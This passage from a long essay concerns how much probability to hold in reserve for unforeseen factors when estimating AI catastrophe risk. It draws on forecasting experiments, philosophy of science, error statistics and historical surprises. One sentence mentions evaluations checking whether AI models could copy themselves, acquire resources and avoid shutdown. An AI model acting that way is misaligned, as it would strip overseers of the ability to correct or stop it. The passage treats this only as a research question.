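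Sempere's own estimates were about 10% for doom and about 40% for advanced power-seeking AI becoming feasible by 2070. The 40% looks low after the progress of the past three years. He didn't derive the 10% from his questions. Lowering an inside estimate of 80% to 10% would take a reserve of 87.5%, even with a fallback probability of zero, so he must have thought that the argument was weak or that its inside estimate should be much lower than 80%.

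An employee of the careers charity 80,000 Hours described making a similar adjustment. The employee found the arguments for high risk fairly persuasive and arrived at a middling probability, then lowered it to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. Another reader asked why people settle on one in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The formula partly explains this. If an argument has an inside estimate of 50%, a person who trusts it only 10% must still say at least 5%. To say 0.1%, they would have to trust it no more than 0.2%, which is hard to reconcile with finding it fairly persuasive.

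### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute gives some idea of how far apart fallback probabilities might be. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were two subject experts and nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

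For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
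|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. "Severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in average well-being.

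The two groups barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Disagreement about the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. The best one was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if the answer was no.

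The two groups disagreed more about the longer term. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that some important tasks would need humans for a long time, and that people would respond to danger. The concerned participants expected AI to go quickly from matching humans to far surpassing them, and thought that humanity would be an obstacle to most goals it might have.

This reflected different views of what happens if nothing special is done. A concerned participant described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success", because they listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, whereas the concerned group did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith's conjunctive model and Soares's disjunctive argument differ in the same way. The disagreement is also close to one about q, because people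 who lose confidence in an argument are likely to return to the outcome they regard as the default.

Neither group was likely to adopt the other's default. The concerned participants said they would learn a great deal if several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the same news would make no difference to the median sceptic.

The medians are only a rough guide to fallback probabilities. The institute chose people because they disagreed, asked for their overall forecasts, and says there is no evidence that anyone can forecast this far ahead. Still, the medians suggest that a reserve matters most for sceptics. If the median sceptic allows a 20% chance of being wrong and uses the concerned group's 20% as the fallback, the forecast rises from 0.12% to about 4.1%, or 34 times as high. If the median concerned participant makes the same allowance and uses the sceptics'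 0.12% as the fallback, the forecast falls from 20% to about 16%.

If the inside estimate is 92%, either group's median gives a similar result as the fallback. With a 20% reserve, the sceptics' median gives 73.6% and the concerned group's gives 77.6%. Only someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely even if the argument fails would keep an estimate near 92%.

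## Unlisted possibilities as a hypothesis of their own

Philosophers of science debated setting aside probability for unlisted possibilities long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In Bayesian theory, a scientist divides a total probability of 100% among the hypotheses that might explain the evidence. This works only if one of them is true, which scientists can rarely guarantee. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony argued for ending the list with a *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the other explanations is correct.

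Shimony thought scientists should start by giving each listed theory a fairly low probability and the catch-all a fairly high one. According to Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), he based this on experience. Science has made a lot of progress, so a theory that serious scientists propose has some chance of being right. But research is difficult, and the theory that eventually succeeded was often one that nobody had thought of when scientists were choosing among its rivals.

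### The missing number in Bayes' theorem

In an exchange published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that the list can end with "something else", which works well enough if people judge that possibility improbable.

But a probability for "something else" isn't enough. For two listed theories T₁ and T₂, a catch-all C and some evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives

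P(T₁ | E) = P(T₁)P(E | T₁) / [P(T₁)P(E | T₁) + P(T₂)P(E | T₂) + P(C)P(E | C)].

The last term contains P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if no listed theory is right. Salmon calls this number totally intractable. The catch-all includes every theory that nobody has thought of or that nobody takes seriously. Some of these would make the evidence certain and others would make it very unlikely, so averaging over them would require guessing the future history of science.

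Suppose T₁ and T₂ start at 40% each and the catch-all at 20%, and the evidence has a 50% chance of appearing if T₁ is true and a 10% chance if T₂ is. If the evidence has a 1% chance of appearing under the catch-all, T₁ rises to 83%. If it has a 90% chance, T₁ rises only to 48%, and the catch-all rises to 43%. In both cases T₁ ends up five times as probable as T₂. Salmon avoided the problem by using only such ratios, which don't depend on the catch-all. Ratios are enough for choosing between two theories, but they don't give an absolute probability for either, and an estimate of AI risk has to be absolute.

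In the AI case, the reserve is the probability of a catch-all hypothesis, and the fallback probability is the chance of catastrophe if that hypothesis is true. Estimators can sort unlisted factors into defeaters and accelerants. The fallback probability is zero for defeaters, so estimators only have to guess it for accelerants. They must also guess how to divide the reserve between the two groups, which is no easier but is a more specific question.

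The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a catch-all is a clear idea, because defining "everything else" would require some grasp of all the possibilities, including those a person can't describe. This is a more general form of Dung's objection. But Steele and Stefánsson grant that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that people can have degrees of belief in things they can't state precisely. They conclude that a person may use catch-alls, though it isn't obvious that rationality requires it. Holding some probability in reserve for unlisted possibilities only requires that catch-alls be permissible.

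### Theories nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford based an argument on the kind of history that had impressed Shimony. Scientists often support a theory by eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022) defines in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* as drawing a conclusion by excluding all the competing alternatives. Such an inference is only as reliable as the list of alternatives. Stanford quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

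According to a review by Votsis, Stanford holds that scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives about as well confirmed as the theories of their day. Darwin, for example, believed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry a parent's traits to its offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material. If earlier scientists kept missing theories that were later accepted, today's scientists are probably missing some too. Stanford calls these missing theories *unconceived alternatives*.

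Many arguments for AI catastrophe also work by elimination, including the one Cappelen and colleagues build on their four survival stories.

Stanford's argument has the same structure as the argument from failed forecasts. In both, a kind of confident reasoning has failed repeatedly, so the latest example will probably fail as well. Like the failed forecasts, his cases may be a biased selection, but survivorship bias doesn't distort his record, because scientists survive the failure of their theories. Critics of AI pessimism infer that catastrophe won't happen, whereas Stanford's history suggests only that something is missing from the list, and a missing theory of advanced AI might be more alarming than the present ones.

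A forecast about the next 20 years may come true or fail before anyone thinks of a better theory. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, lasted more than two centuries before general relativity replaced it. Known factors were enough to make the forecasts of Crookes and Ehrlich fail.

A common objection is that Stanford's cases show only that individual scientists failed to think of the alternatives, and that science as a whole might still have done so. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) considers two replies and finds both inadequate. He also argues that Stanford gives no evidence that plausible unconceived alternatives to present and future theories are likely.

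The objection has some force for AI, because readers often supply what an author misses. Titotal found a premise that Soares had left unstated, and Dung proposed a fifth way of surviving in addition to the four from Cappelen and colleagues. An estimator who has read the whole debate should therefore reserve less probability for unforeseen defeaters than one who has read only Soares. But a group can share a blind spot, particularly if, as Sempere suspects, the people who find its arguments unconvincing leave to work on something else.

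### When someone names a new possibility

In the standard Bayesian account, a person learns by ruling out possibilities and redistributing their probability among the rest. *Awareness growth* happens when someone starts to consider a possibility that had never occurred to them. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered that he might sink, turn back or reach India, but could not have listed the discovery of a new continent.

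Karni and Vierø, who are economists, propose that the new possibility should take its probability from the old ones in proportion. If P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Karni and Vierø call their rule *reverse Bayesianism*: when someone discovers a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones shrink but keep the same ratios to each other. Suppose Columbus had given a 60% probability to reaching India and 40% to everything else he had thought of. If he then gave 10% to finding a new continent, the old figures would fall to 54% and 36%. The rule doesn't determine the 10%. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine anyone's starting probabilities either.

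Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new idea is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. The new possibility shouldn't take probability equally from the other two, because it removes most of your reason for suspecting an affair.

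The same thing can happen when a new idea only divides old possibilities more finely. Suppose you wonder whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then it occurs to you that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy dialogue, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely, although you have seen no new evidence about the film.

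A defender could separate these cases into two steps, first adding the new possibility while keeping the old probabilities in proportion, and then learning something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial because nothing prompts it. Roussos (2024) divides the process differently in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, where people must first work out how the new idea changes their set of possibilities before they can ask how to extend their old probabilities to it. On either view, keeping the old ratios is reasonable only if the new possibility has no bearing on them.

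### Moving five points out of the reserve

In a hypothetical AI estimate, an estimator reserves 15% for unforeseen defeaters and, for simplicity, nothing for accelerants. The inside estimate is 80%, so the total risk is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. Someone then describes a defeater that nobody had thought of. The estimator gives it a 5% chance of being real and takes those 5 points from the reserve. A second estimator starts with the same inside estimate but no reserve, and follows reverse Bayesianism.

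| | Reserve, before | Reserve, after | No reserve, before | No reserve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 68% | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Survival for reasons already listed | 17% | 17% | 20% | 19% |
| The newly named defeater | – | 5% | – | 5% |
| Unforeseen defeaters | 15% | 10% | – | – |

(The table ignores the chance that two defeaters are real at once.)

The first estimator's total stays at 68%, because the reserve already covered a discovery like this. In the formula (1 − r)p + rq, the inside estimate p drops from 80% to about 76% because the argument now includes the new defeater, and the smaller reserve offsets this drop. An estimator who gave the new defeater its 5% but left the reserve at 15% would have only 80% left for everything else, and the total would fall to 64%. Without some further reason to keep the reserve at 15%, this estimator would be counting the same discovery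 twice.

The second estimator has to lower the total, and will have to lower it again whenever someone names another plausible defeater. If the estimator expects this, it makes more sense to lower the total now by keeping a reserve for defeaters not yet named. By the same reasoning, someone who expects to hear of new accelerants should raise the total now.

The first estimator's total should still change in some cases. The new defeater might be more probable than the whole reserve. If the estimator gives it 20% and keeps 10% for other unlisted defeaters, the remaining 70% gives a total of 56%. Or researchers might test the new defeater and find that it isn't real. The estimator then redistributes its 5 points among the other possibilities in proportion to their probabilities, and the total rises to about 72%. This rise is ordinary Bayesian learning, because the earlier total allowed for the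 chance that the defeater was real.

The new idea might also affect the old probabilities, as the surprise party did. Suppose the new defeater is that long plans fail for any mind, however intelligent, because small prediction errors add up. A weaker version of this effect wouldn't block every route, but it might lead AI systems to make mistakes that people could catch, so the estimator may become more hopeful about oversight. If this lowers the inside estimate, which leaves the new defeater aside, from 80% to 75%, the total falls to 64%. The estimator has to judge without a formula whether such a change is justified. Leaving the total alone is a sensible default, and anyone who changes it should be able to say which old probability the new idea affected, and why.

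### What should change the reserve

The example assumes that naming one defeater leaves fewer to find. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, point out that discoveries don't always work this way. Finding new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, but the discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA opened up new questions and made people feel more ignorant. If a new defeater belongs to a class that nobody had examined, an estimator could reasonably keep the reserve at 15% after naming it and accept the lower total of 64%.

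Evidence that fits none of the listed views should also enlarge the reserve. Salmon gives the example of dark lines that the physicist David Brewster found in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain them. Salmon writes that, in hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong" at that point, since the lines later played a part in the overthrow of classical physics. If AI systems kept behaving in ways that neither optimists nor pessimists expected, that would be a reason to think both were missing something, though it wouldn't show whether the missing factor was a defeater or an accelerant.

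Long scrutiny that turns up no new defeater should shrink the reserve, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an unforeseen defeater exists, and a search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85) ≈ 8%,

and the total risk rises from 68% to about 74%. If the search had only a 10% chance of success, the reserve would barely move, from 15% to 13.7%. Malthus's readers could have studied his argument for years without thinking of synthetic fertiliser. Debate is good at finding unstated premises and much worse at finding facts that depend on undiscovered science. How often new defeaters have turned up so far is evidence too, and statisticians have methods, such as Good–Turing estimation, for turning counts of that kind into a probability.

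The reserve for unlisted possibilities should be open to change by evidence. There could always be something nobody has thought of, but that doesn't support any particular number. A fixed reserve of 15% for defeaters, unknown factors that would stop every route to catastrophe, would keep the estimate at or below 85% whatever happened. If AI systems had already disabled the world's armies and were shutting down its farms, such a factor would be much harder to believe in than it is today, and the reserve should have nearly disappeared. An estimator can fairly say that no evidence so far has had much bearing on the reserve, but one who can't describe any evidence that would change it has no good reason to choose 15% over 5% or 50%.

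## How large the reserve should be

A reserve that changes with evidence still needs a starting value, which could come from the record of how wrong experts have been before. Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, wanted risk analysts to allow for unsuspected errors. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), he collected old measurements and forecasts that came with a margin of error and checked how often the truth lay far outside it.

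### How far off measurements and projections were

To compare errors in different quantities, Shlyakhter divided each error by the uncertainty that its author had claimed. If A is the old value, Δ its stated standard error and a the true value (in practice, often a much more precise later measurement), the normalised error is

x = (a − A) / Δ.

In 1961, for example, physicists gave the mass of the electron as 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 they knew it was about 0.000023 higher, so x, the error divided by the standard error, was 3.3. If errors follow a bell curve, x should be beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time, and beyond 3.3 about once in 1,000 estimates.

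The real errors were larger. Shlyakhter compared 340 pairs of old and new measurements from three sets of data in particle and nuclear physics. Depending on the set, 15–30% of the errors were beyond 2 standard deviations. About 5% were beyond 4, some 700 times as many as the normal curve predicts. He found a similar pattern in soil samples from around a former uranium plant in Ohio, which a laboratory had remeasured because of a lawsuit.

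Forecasts were worse. Shlyakhter used United Nations projections of national populations in 1985, made in the early 1970s, and American government projections of energy production and use in 1990, made three to seven years ahead. Each gave a low, middle and high figure. He assumed that the forecasters saw a 68% chance of the true figure falling between the low and high ones, so he counted half that range as one standard error. On the curve he fitted to the results, the true figure was more than three standard errors from the middle one about a third of the time, compared with 0.3% under a normal curve. The energy forecasts made closer to 1990 had smaller errors, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the errors were no smaller relative to those ranges.

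Even these figures leave out the worst misses. In a companion chapter, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), he reports dropping 31 of 164 countries because of extreme errors, some of which came from unexpected migration or politically motivated reporting. He also dropped about a quarter of the energy projections, which were off by more than 100 standard errors, reasoning that ordinary uncertainty in the model's inputs couldn't explain misses that large. But an estimator looking for unforeseen factors should be especially interested in those misses. With the dropped projections put back, roughly half of the energy projections missed by more than three standard errors.

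### The exponential tail and the recommended widening

Shlyakhter explained the pattern by supposing that experts are right on average but understate their uncertainty by varying amounts. Suppose the true standard error is t times the stated one, where t is at least 1 and differs from case to case. Mixing normal curves of many widths produces a curve whose tail shrinks exponentially, which is much slower than a normal tail. A single number, u, describes how widely t varies. For u of at least 1 and errors of at least 3, the chance of an error larger than x is roughly

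exp(−|x| / (0.7u + 0.6)).

When u is zero, the curve is normal again. The data fitted a u of about 1 for measurements and about 3 for projections.

| | u | Standard errors either side needed to cover the truth 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0 | 2.0 |
| Physical measurements | 1 | 3.8 |
| Population and energy projections | 3 | about 8 |

Shlyakhter recommended roughly doubling new ranges for measurements and quadrupling them for projections. This can greatly increase small probabilities. When he applied the smaller correction to a forecast of sea-level rise, the estimated chance of a rise of more than 150 cm by 2050 went from about five in a million to 1.8%.

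This method is harder to apply to AI, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and there is no range to widen. It can be applied to a disaster that consists of crossing a threshold, as when the demand for wheat exceeds the supply. Suppose a forecaster uses a normal curve and gives a shortage a 90% chance. The chance falls to about 78% with u at 1 and to about 68% with u at 3. Reserves of 14% and 24% for unforeseen defeaters would have the same effects, respectively.

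Those percentages are probably too high for unforeseen defeaters alone, because Shlyakhter's errors include every way of being wrong. A forecaster who knew about migration but underestimated it would contribute to u as much as one who had never thought of it. Soares's estimate of more than 90% also isn't a distance from a threshold in any measurable unit.

Choosing u raises the problem of reference classes again. Shlyakhter advised using the data set that most resembles the new case, and accepted that available records are usually only partly relevant. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a study in which thousands of people made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. They tended to be overconfident, but Friedman thinks it is hard to tell how far the finding extends to national security officials. Applying a correction from energy projections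 to superhuman AI is a much larger extrapolation, since those officials at least forecast events similar to the ones in the study.

### Causes that have appeared only once

Shlyakhter's method measures the size of past errors and ignores their causes. The Good–Turing estimate uses the causes, and it was designed for the question of how likely the next case is to be of a kind nobody has seen. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, published it with credit to Turing. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagined someone who catches N animals at random and finds that n₁ of the species appear only once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then about

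n₁ / N.

This is because an animal that is the only one of its species in the sample would have been new to someone who had caught all the others, and no other animal would have been. The next animal should therefore be new about as often as such animals occur in the sample.

An invented example applies this to forecasts of disaster. Suppose someone collects 20 failed forecasts and sorts them by what undid them, and 6 of the 20 have a cause that appears only once. The next forecast to fail then has about a 30% chance (6/20) of failing through a new kind of cause. If 60% of such forecasts fail, the reserve for unforeseen defeaters is

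0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

The method works well when samples are large and random. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where a program can generate random inputs and count the kinds of behaviour they produce. The estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that an error remains undiscovered. *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage* (Zhang and Zhang, 2009) applies the method to 2,568 gene fragments from tomato flowers, of which 1,434 came from genes that appeared only once. The chance that the next fragment would come from a new gene was about 56%, with a 95% range of 54–58%.

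The estimate is much less precise with twenty forecasts. If two of the causes in the invented example appear exactly twice, the same formula gives a 95% range of about 2% to 58% for the share of new causes. With a 60% failure rate, the reserve could be anywhere from 1% to 35%. These ranges are rough because the formula is meant for large samples, and Good warned that his results apply better when n₁ is larger.

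A recent correction for small samples, from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), doesn't help much. It pulls the estimate towards 50% when the estimate depends heavily on kinds seen only once. In the paper's worked example, a language model answers the same question 15 times, and three of its six different answers appear only once. The plain estimate is 20%, the corrected estimate is 20.4%, and the assumed true figure is 21%. With the paper's settings, the correction would move the 30% estimate for failed forecasts by less than half a percentage point. The pull towards 50% is also merely noncommittal, and adds no information about how forecasts fail.

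### How the sorting changes the answer

Animals come in species, but nobody has a standard way to sort the causes of failed forecasts. The famine forecasts show how much this matters. They supply six entries, two each: falling births and farm science (synthetic nitrogen with plant breeding) for Malthus, new wheat land and nitrogen fixation for Crookes, and falling births and high-yield seeds for Ehrlich. These can give almost any answer:

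| Kinds of cause | Kinds seen once | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More food; fewer births | 0 | 0% |
| Higher yields; new land; fewer births | 1 | 17% |
| Each entry its own kind, except falling births | 4 | 67% |

All three ways of sorting are reasonable. The broadest makes new causes look impossible, and the narrowest makes them look more likely than old ones. Fixing the categories before looking at the cases would prevent estimators from choosing them to suit a conclusion, but it wouldn't make any one set correct.

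The estimate also measures the wrong kind of novelty. It counts a cause as new if no earlier forecast in the sample failed that way, whereas a defeater is unforeseen if nobody had listed it for the forecast in question. Nitrogen fixation might well count as new in a sample of failed forecasts, even though Crookes himself had called for it. Conversely, "a new technology" would count as a familiar kind of cause even if no one had imagined the particular technology. The 18% is therefore a proxy for the reserve, and could be too high or too low.

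### A record with no catastrophes

Laplace's formula for small records, the *rule of succession*, requires no sorting, but its answer depends entirely on how many cases someone counts. With no catastrophes in n forecasts, it gives 1/(n + 2), hence the 11% for Landau-Taylor's seven cases. Treating nuclear winter and fallout as one fear, and pollution and global warming as another, leaves five cases and raises the chance to 14%. Counting 100 separate scares lowers it to 1%.

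A record with no catastrophes also rules out very little. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) describes the usual way to find an upper limit on the rate. If each case has a chance θ of ending in catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives the highest plausible rate, which is about 3/n when n is large and 35% for seven cases.

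More importantly, this figure is the chance of a catastrophe, not the size of the reserve. A record of zero catastrophes might help someone choose a fallback probability, if they trusted the reference class and corrected for survivorship. But it doesn't show why the forecasts failed, so it can't show how often the reason was an unlisted factor.

Laplace knew that his rule of succession was for people who had only a count of past cases. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and got about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. People who argue about AI also have reasons to consider besides such a count.

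The rule can be extended to many kinds of outcome, but only if one knows how many kinds exist. Painsky gives the example of 58 new cancers among young Māori women and girls in New Zealand, which covered 37 of the 75 types in the study. The absence of the other 38 doesn't show that they never occur in this group. Laplace's method adds one imaginary case to every type, so the 38 unseen types together get a probability of 38/133, or 29%. But there are many more than 75 types of cancer, and if the list had 200, the unseen ones would get 63% on the same evidence. Nobody can count the kinds of defeater that no one has thought of, so this version of the rule can't determine the size of the reserve.

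The ordinary rule is a little more useful for estimating how often an unlisted factor is decisive. Among Malthus, Crookes, Ehrlich and Russell, only Malthus was clearly wrong because of a factor nobody had listed. One case in four gives (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or a third. If he was wrong mainly because of falling births, which he had considered, the count is zero in four and the rule gives a sixth. Multiplying these fractions by the same 60% failure rate as before gives a reserve of 20% or 10%.

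This count addresses the right question but has hardly any data. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases, one of each kind, which make up a third of the evidence here. With one unlisted cause in four cases, the 95% range for the share of unlisted causes is about 5% to 72%. The four men are also not a random sample, and they are famous for having been wrong.

### Allowances that are already in the estimate

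Any of these numbers will be too large for an estimate that already includes a reserve. Shlyakhter advised analysts to finish their ordinary calculation first, then apply the safety factor and state it clearly, so that a reader could remove it. Soares, Sempere, and the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 experiment instead gave overall figures, so a reader can't tell how much of each figure is based on argument and how much is reserve.

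Suppose a published estimate of 92% combines an inside estimate of 97% with a 5% reserve for defeaters (0.95 × 0.97). A reader who thinks the reserve should be 18% should replace the 5% with 18%, which gives 0.82 × 0.97, or about 80%. Taking 18% off the published figure instead gives about 76%, because it counts some of the doubt twice.

How much of the reserve to apply depends on how much the estimate already allows for unforeseen factors. Soares's figure includes some chance that his model is badly wrong, so a reader should apply only the difference between their own allowance and his. The 80,000 Hours employee who settled on about 5% had already made a very large allowance, so a reader has little reason to make another. Cappelen and colleagues' totals include nothing for unlisted ways of surviving, so the whole reserve applies. An 18% reserve lowers their pessimist's 65.6% to about 54%.

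Using the whole failure rate as the reserve could also double count familiar causes of failure, which belong in the inside estimate. In the invented record, 60% of forecasts fail: 18% from new causes and 42% from familiar ones, including people's efforts to prevent the disaster. Of the forecasts that no new cause undoes, about half (42 out of 82) still fail. An inside estimate of 92% leaves only 8% for all the listed ways of surviving, so someone who trusted this record would have to revise the inside estimate much more than the reserve.

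### The range that is left

The middle figures are 14–24% from Shlyakhter's widening, 18% from the Good–Turing example, and 10–20% from counting the four forecasters. Much of their agreement is artificial, because the last two depend on the same invented failure rate of 60%, and Shlyakhter's includes ordinary misjudgement of known factors.

The evidence supports only a rough range for unforeseen defeaters, from a few per cent to about a third. Malthus's case is a good reason not to choose zero, particularly for a forecast that looks a century ahead. If 60% of such forecasts fail, a reserve of more than a third would mean that unlisted factors caused over half of the failures, which is hard to reconcile with the cases of Crookes, Ehrlich and Russell. For someone who needs a number, 10–20% seems a sensible choice within the range, though it is a matter of judgement.

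Even this vague range limits the overall estimate. A reserve of 10% for defeaters rules out an overall estimate above 90%. But a reserve of a third would lower an inside estimate of 92% only to about 61%. If 60% of forecasts fail, unlisted factors would have to account for three-quarters of those failures for the reserve to bring the estimate below 50%.

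## Unforeseen factors that made things worse or faster

The range of a few per cent to about a third covers only unforeseen defeaters. There have also been unforeseen accelerants, which are factors that nobody had listed that made dangers larger than experts expected or brought them on sooner.

Accelerants matter most to people whose estimates are low. For example, five independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 23%, and an accelerant that doubles each chance to 10% raises the total to 41%. With the 40% routes from the earlier example, an accelerant that raised each chance to 60% would lift the total only from 92% to 99%.

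We can most easily tell that experts missed a factor that made things worse or faster when they had made a numerical prediction beforehand, as atmospheric chemists and bomb designers had.

### Chlorine over Antarctica

In the early 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were adding chlorine to the stratosphere, the layer of air about 10–50 km up. Chlorine destroys ozone, and the stratosphere holds most of the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) recounts that in 1982 an American scientific panel expected the world to lose 5–9% of its ozone over 100 years if CFC use continued at its 1977 rate.

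Only three years later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin reported that October ozone over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%. By 1987 the loss was more than 50%, and it reached 95% in places at altitudes between 15 and 20 km. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues note in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes* that none of the chemical models had predicted a change of this size.

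The models included chlorine but treated most of it as harmless, because after sunlight breaks up a CFC molecule, most of the chlorine ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't react with ozone. Chemists expected the little that stays free to destroy ozone mainly at an altitude of about 40 km, in a cycle that needs single oxygen atoms. Strong ultraviolet light makes those atoms, but hardly any of that light reaches the lower stratosphere over Antarctica at the end of winter, so under the chemistry known at the time, little ozone should have been lost there.

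*On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* showed that reactions between gases could not explain the loss, and explored one that might happen on the surfaces of clouds. Later research filled in the steps:

1. In the dark of winter, a ring of strong winds closes off the air over Antarctica, which cools to below −80 °C.
2. Thin clouds form, although the air is extremely dry. On the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds turn into chlorine gas, Cl₂.
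3. The sun returns in late August, and ordinary visible light is enough to split the gas into free chlorine atoms.
4. The chlorine atoms destroy ozone in a cycle that needs no loose oxygen:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2Cl + O₂

The last step releases the chlorine, which can then repeat the cycle. This cycle and a related one involving bromine remove 1–2% of the ozone every day, and by early October almost none is left between 16 and 20 km.

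The 30% and the 5–9% measure different things, because the panel's figure was for the whole planet. By 1992 the hole was about as large as North America, or 5% of the Earth's surface, so halving the ozone inside it reduced the world's total by only about 2% for part of the year. The models were much more wrong about when and where the loss would occur than about the global amount. Solomon (1999) reports that ozone near 40 km has fallen by about 10%, as the models predicted. They were right about that route to ozone loss but left out a faster one.

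Explorers had reported the polar clouds around 1900, but nobody knew that they affected the chemistry. The cloud reactions therefore count as an unforeseen factor even under a strict test, and they overturned a three-year-old forecast. In the famine cases, the one clearly unlisted factor took more than a century to appear.

The surprise also helped to produce a remedy. The ozone hole appeared early, over a continent where hardly anyone lives, which left time to act. In 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the cause, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to control CFCs. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation of a world without the agreement, in which emissions grow by 3% a year and large ozone losses cover the entire globe by 2060.

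### The lithium in Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo bomb, which Ord and colleagues use as their example of a bad model, exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says the bomb's designers predicted 6 to 7 megatons. *Redactions* (2013) gives 6 megatons as the highest prediction, which would make the explosion two and a half times as large as predicted.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium is rare and decays, so the designers planned to make it during the explosion. They used a solid fuel of deuterium combined with lithium, because a neutron can split lithium-6 into tritium and helium. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers expected the other 60%, lithium-7, to be inert, but the neutrons from fusion were fast enough to break it up. The National Interest's *America’s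 Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains that this also produced tritium and helium, and that the extra tritium fed the explosion.

A mistake about one kind of nucleus made several dangers worse at once. The extra fusion made the blast bigger and released more neutrons, which split more of the uranium in the bomb. That fission was a major source of fallout, which spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

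According to the hobby website Sonicbomb, the physicist J. Carson Mark, who headed theoretical design at Los Alamos, thought the explosion's yield might be as much as 20% higher than calculated, or little more than 8 megatons. This general allowance for error was much too small because it did not include what actually caused the larger yield.

### A chain reaction that would die out

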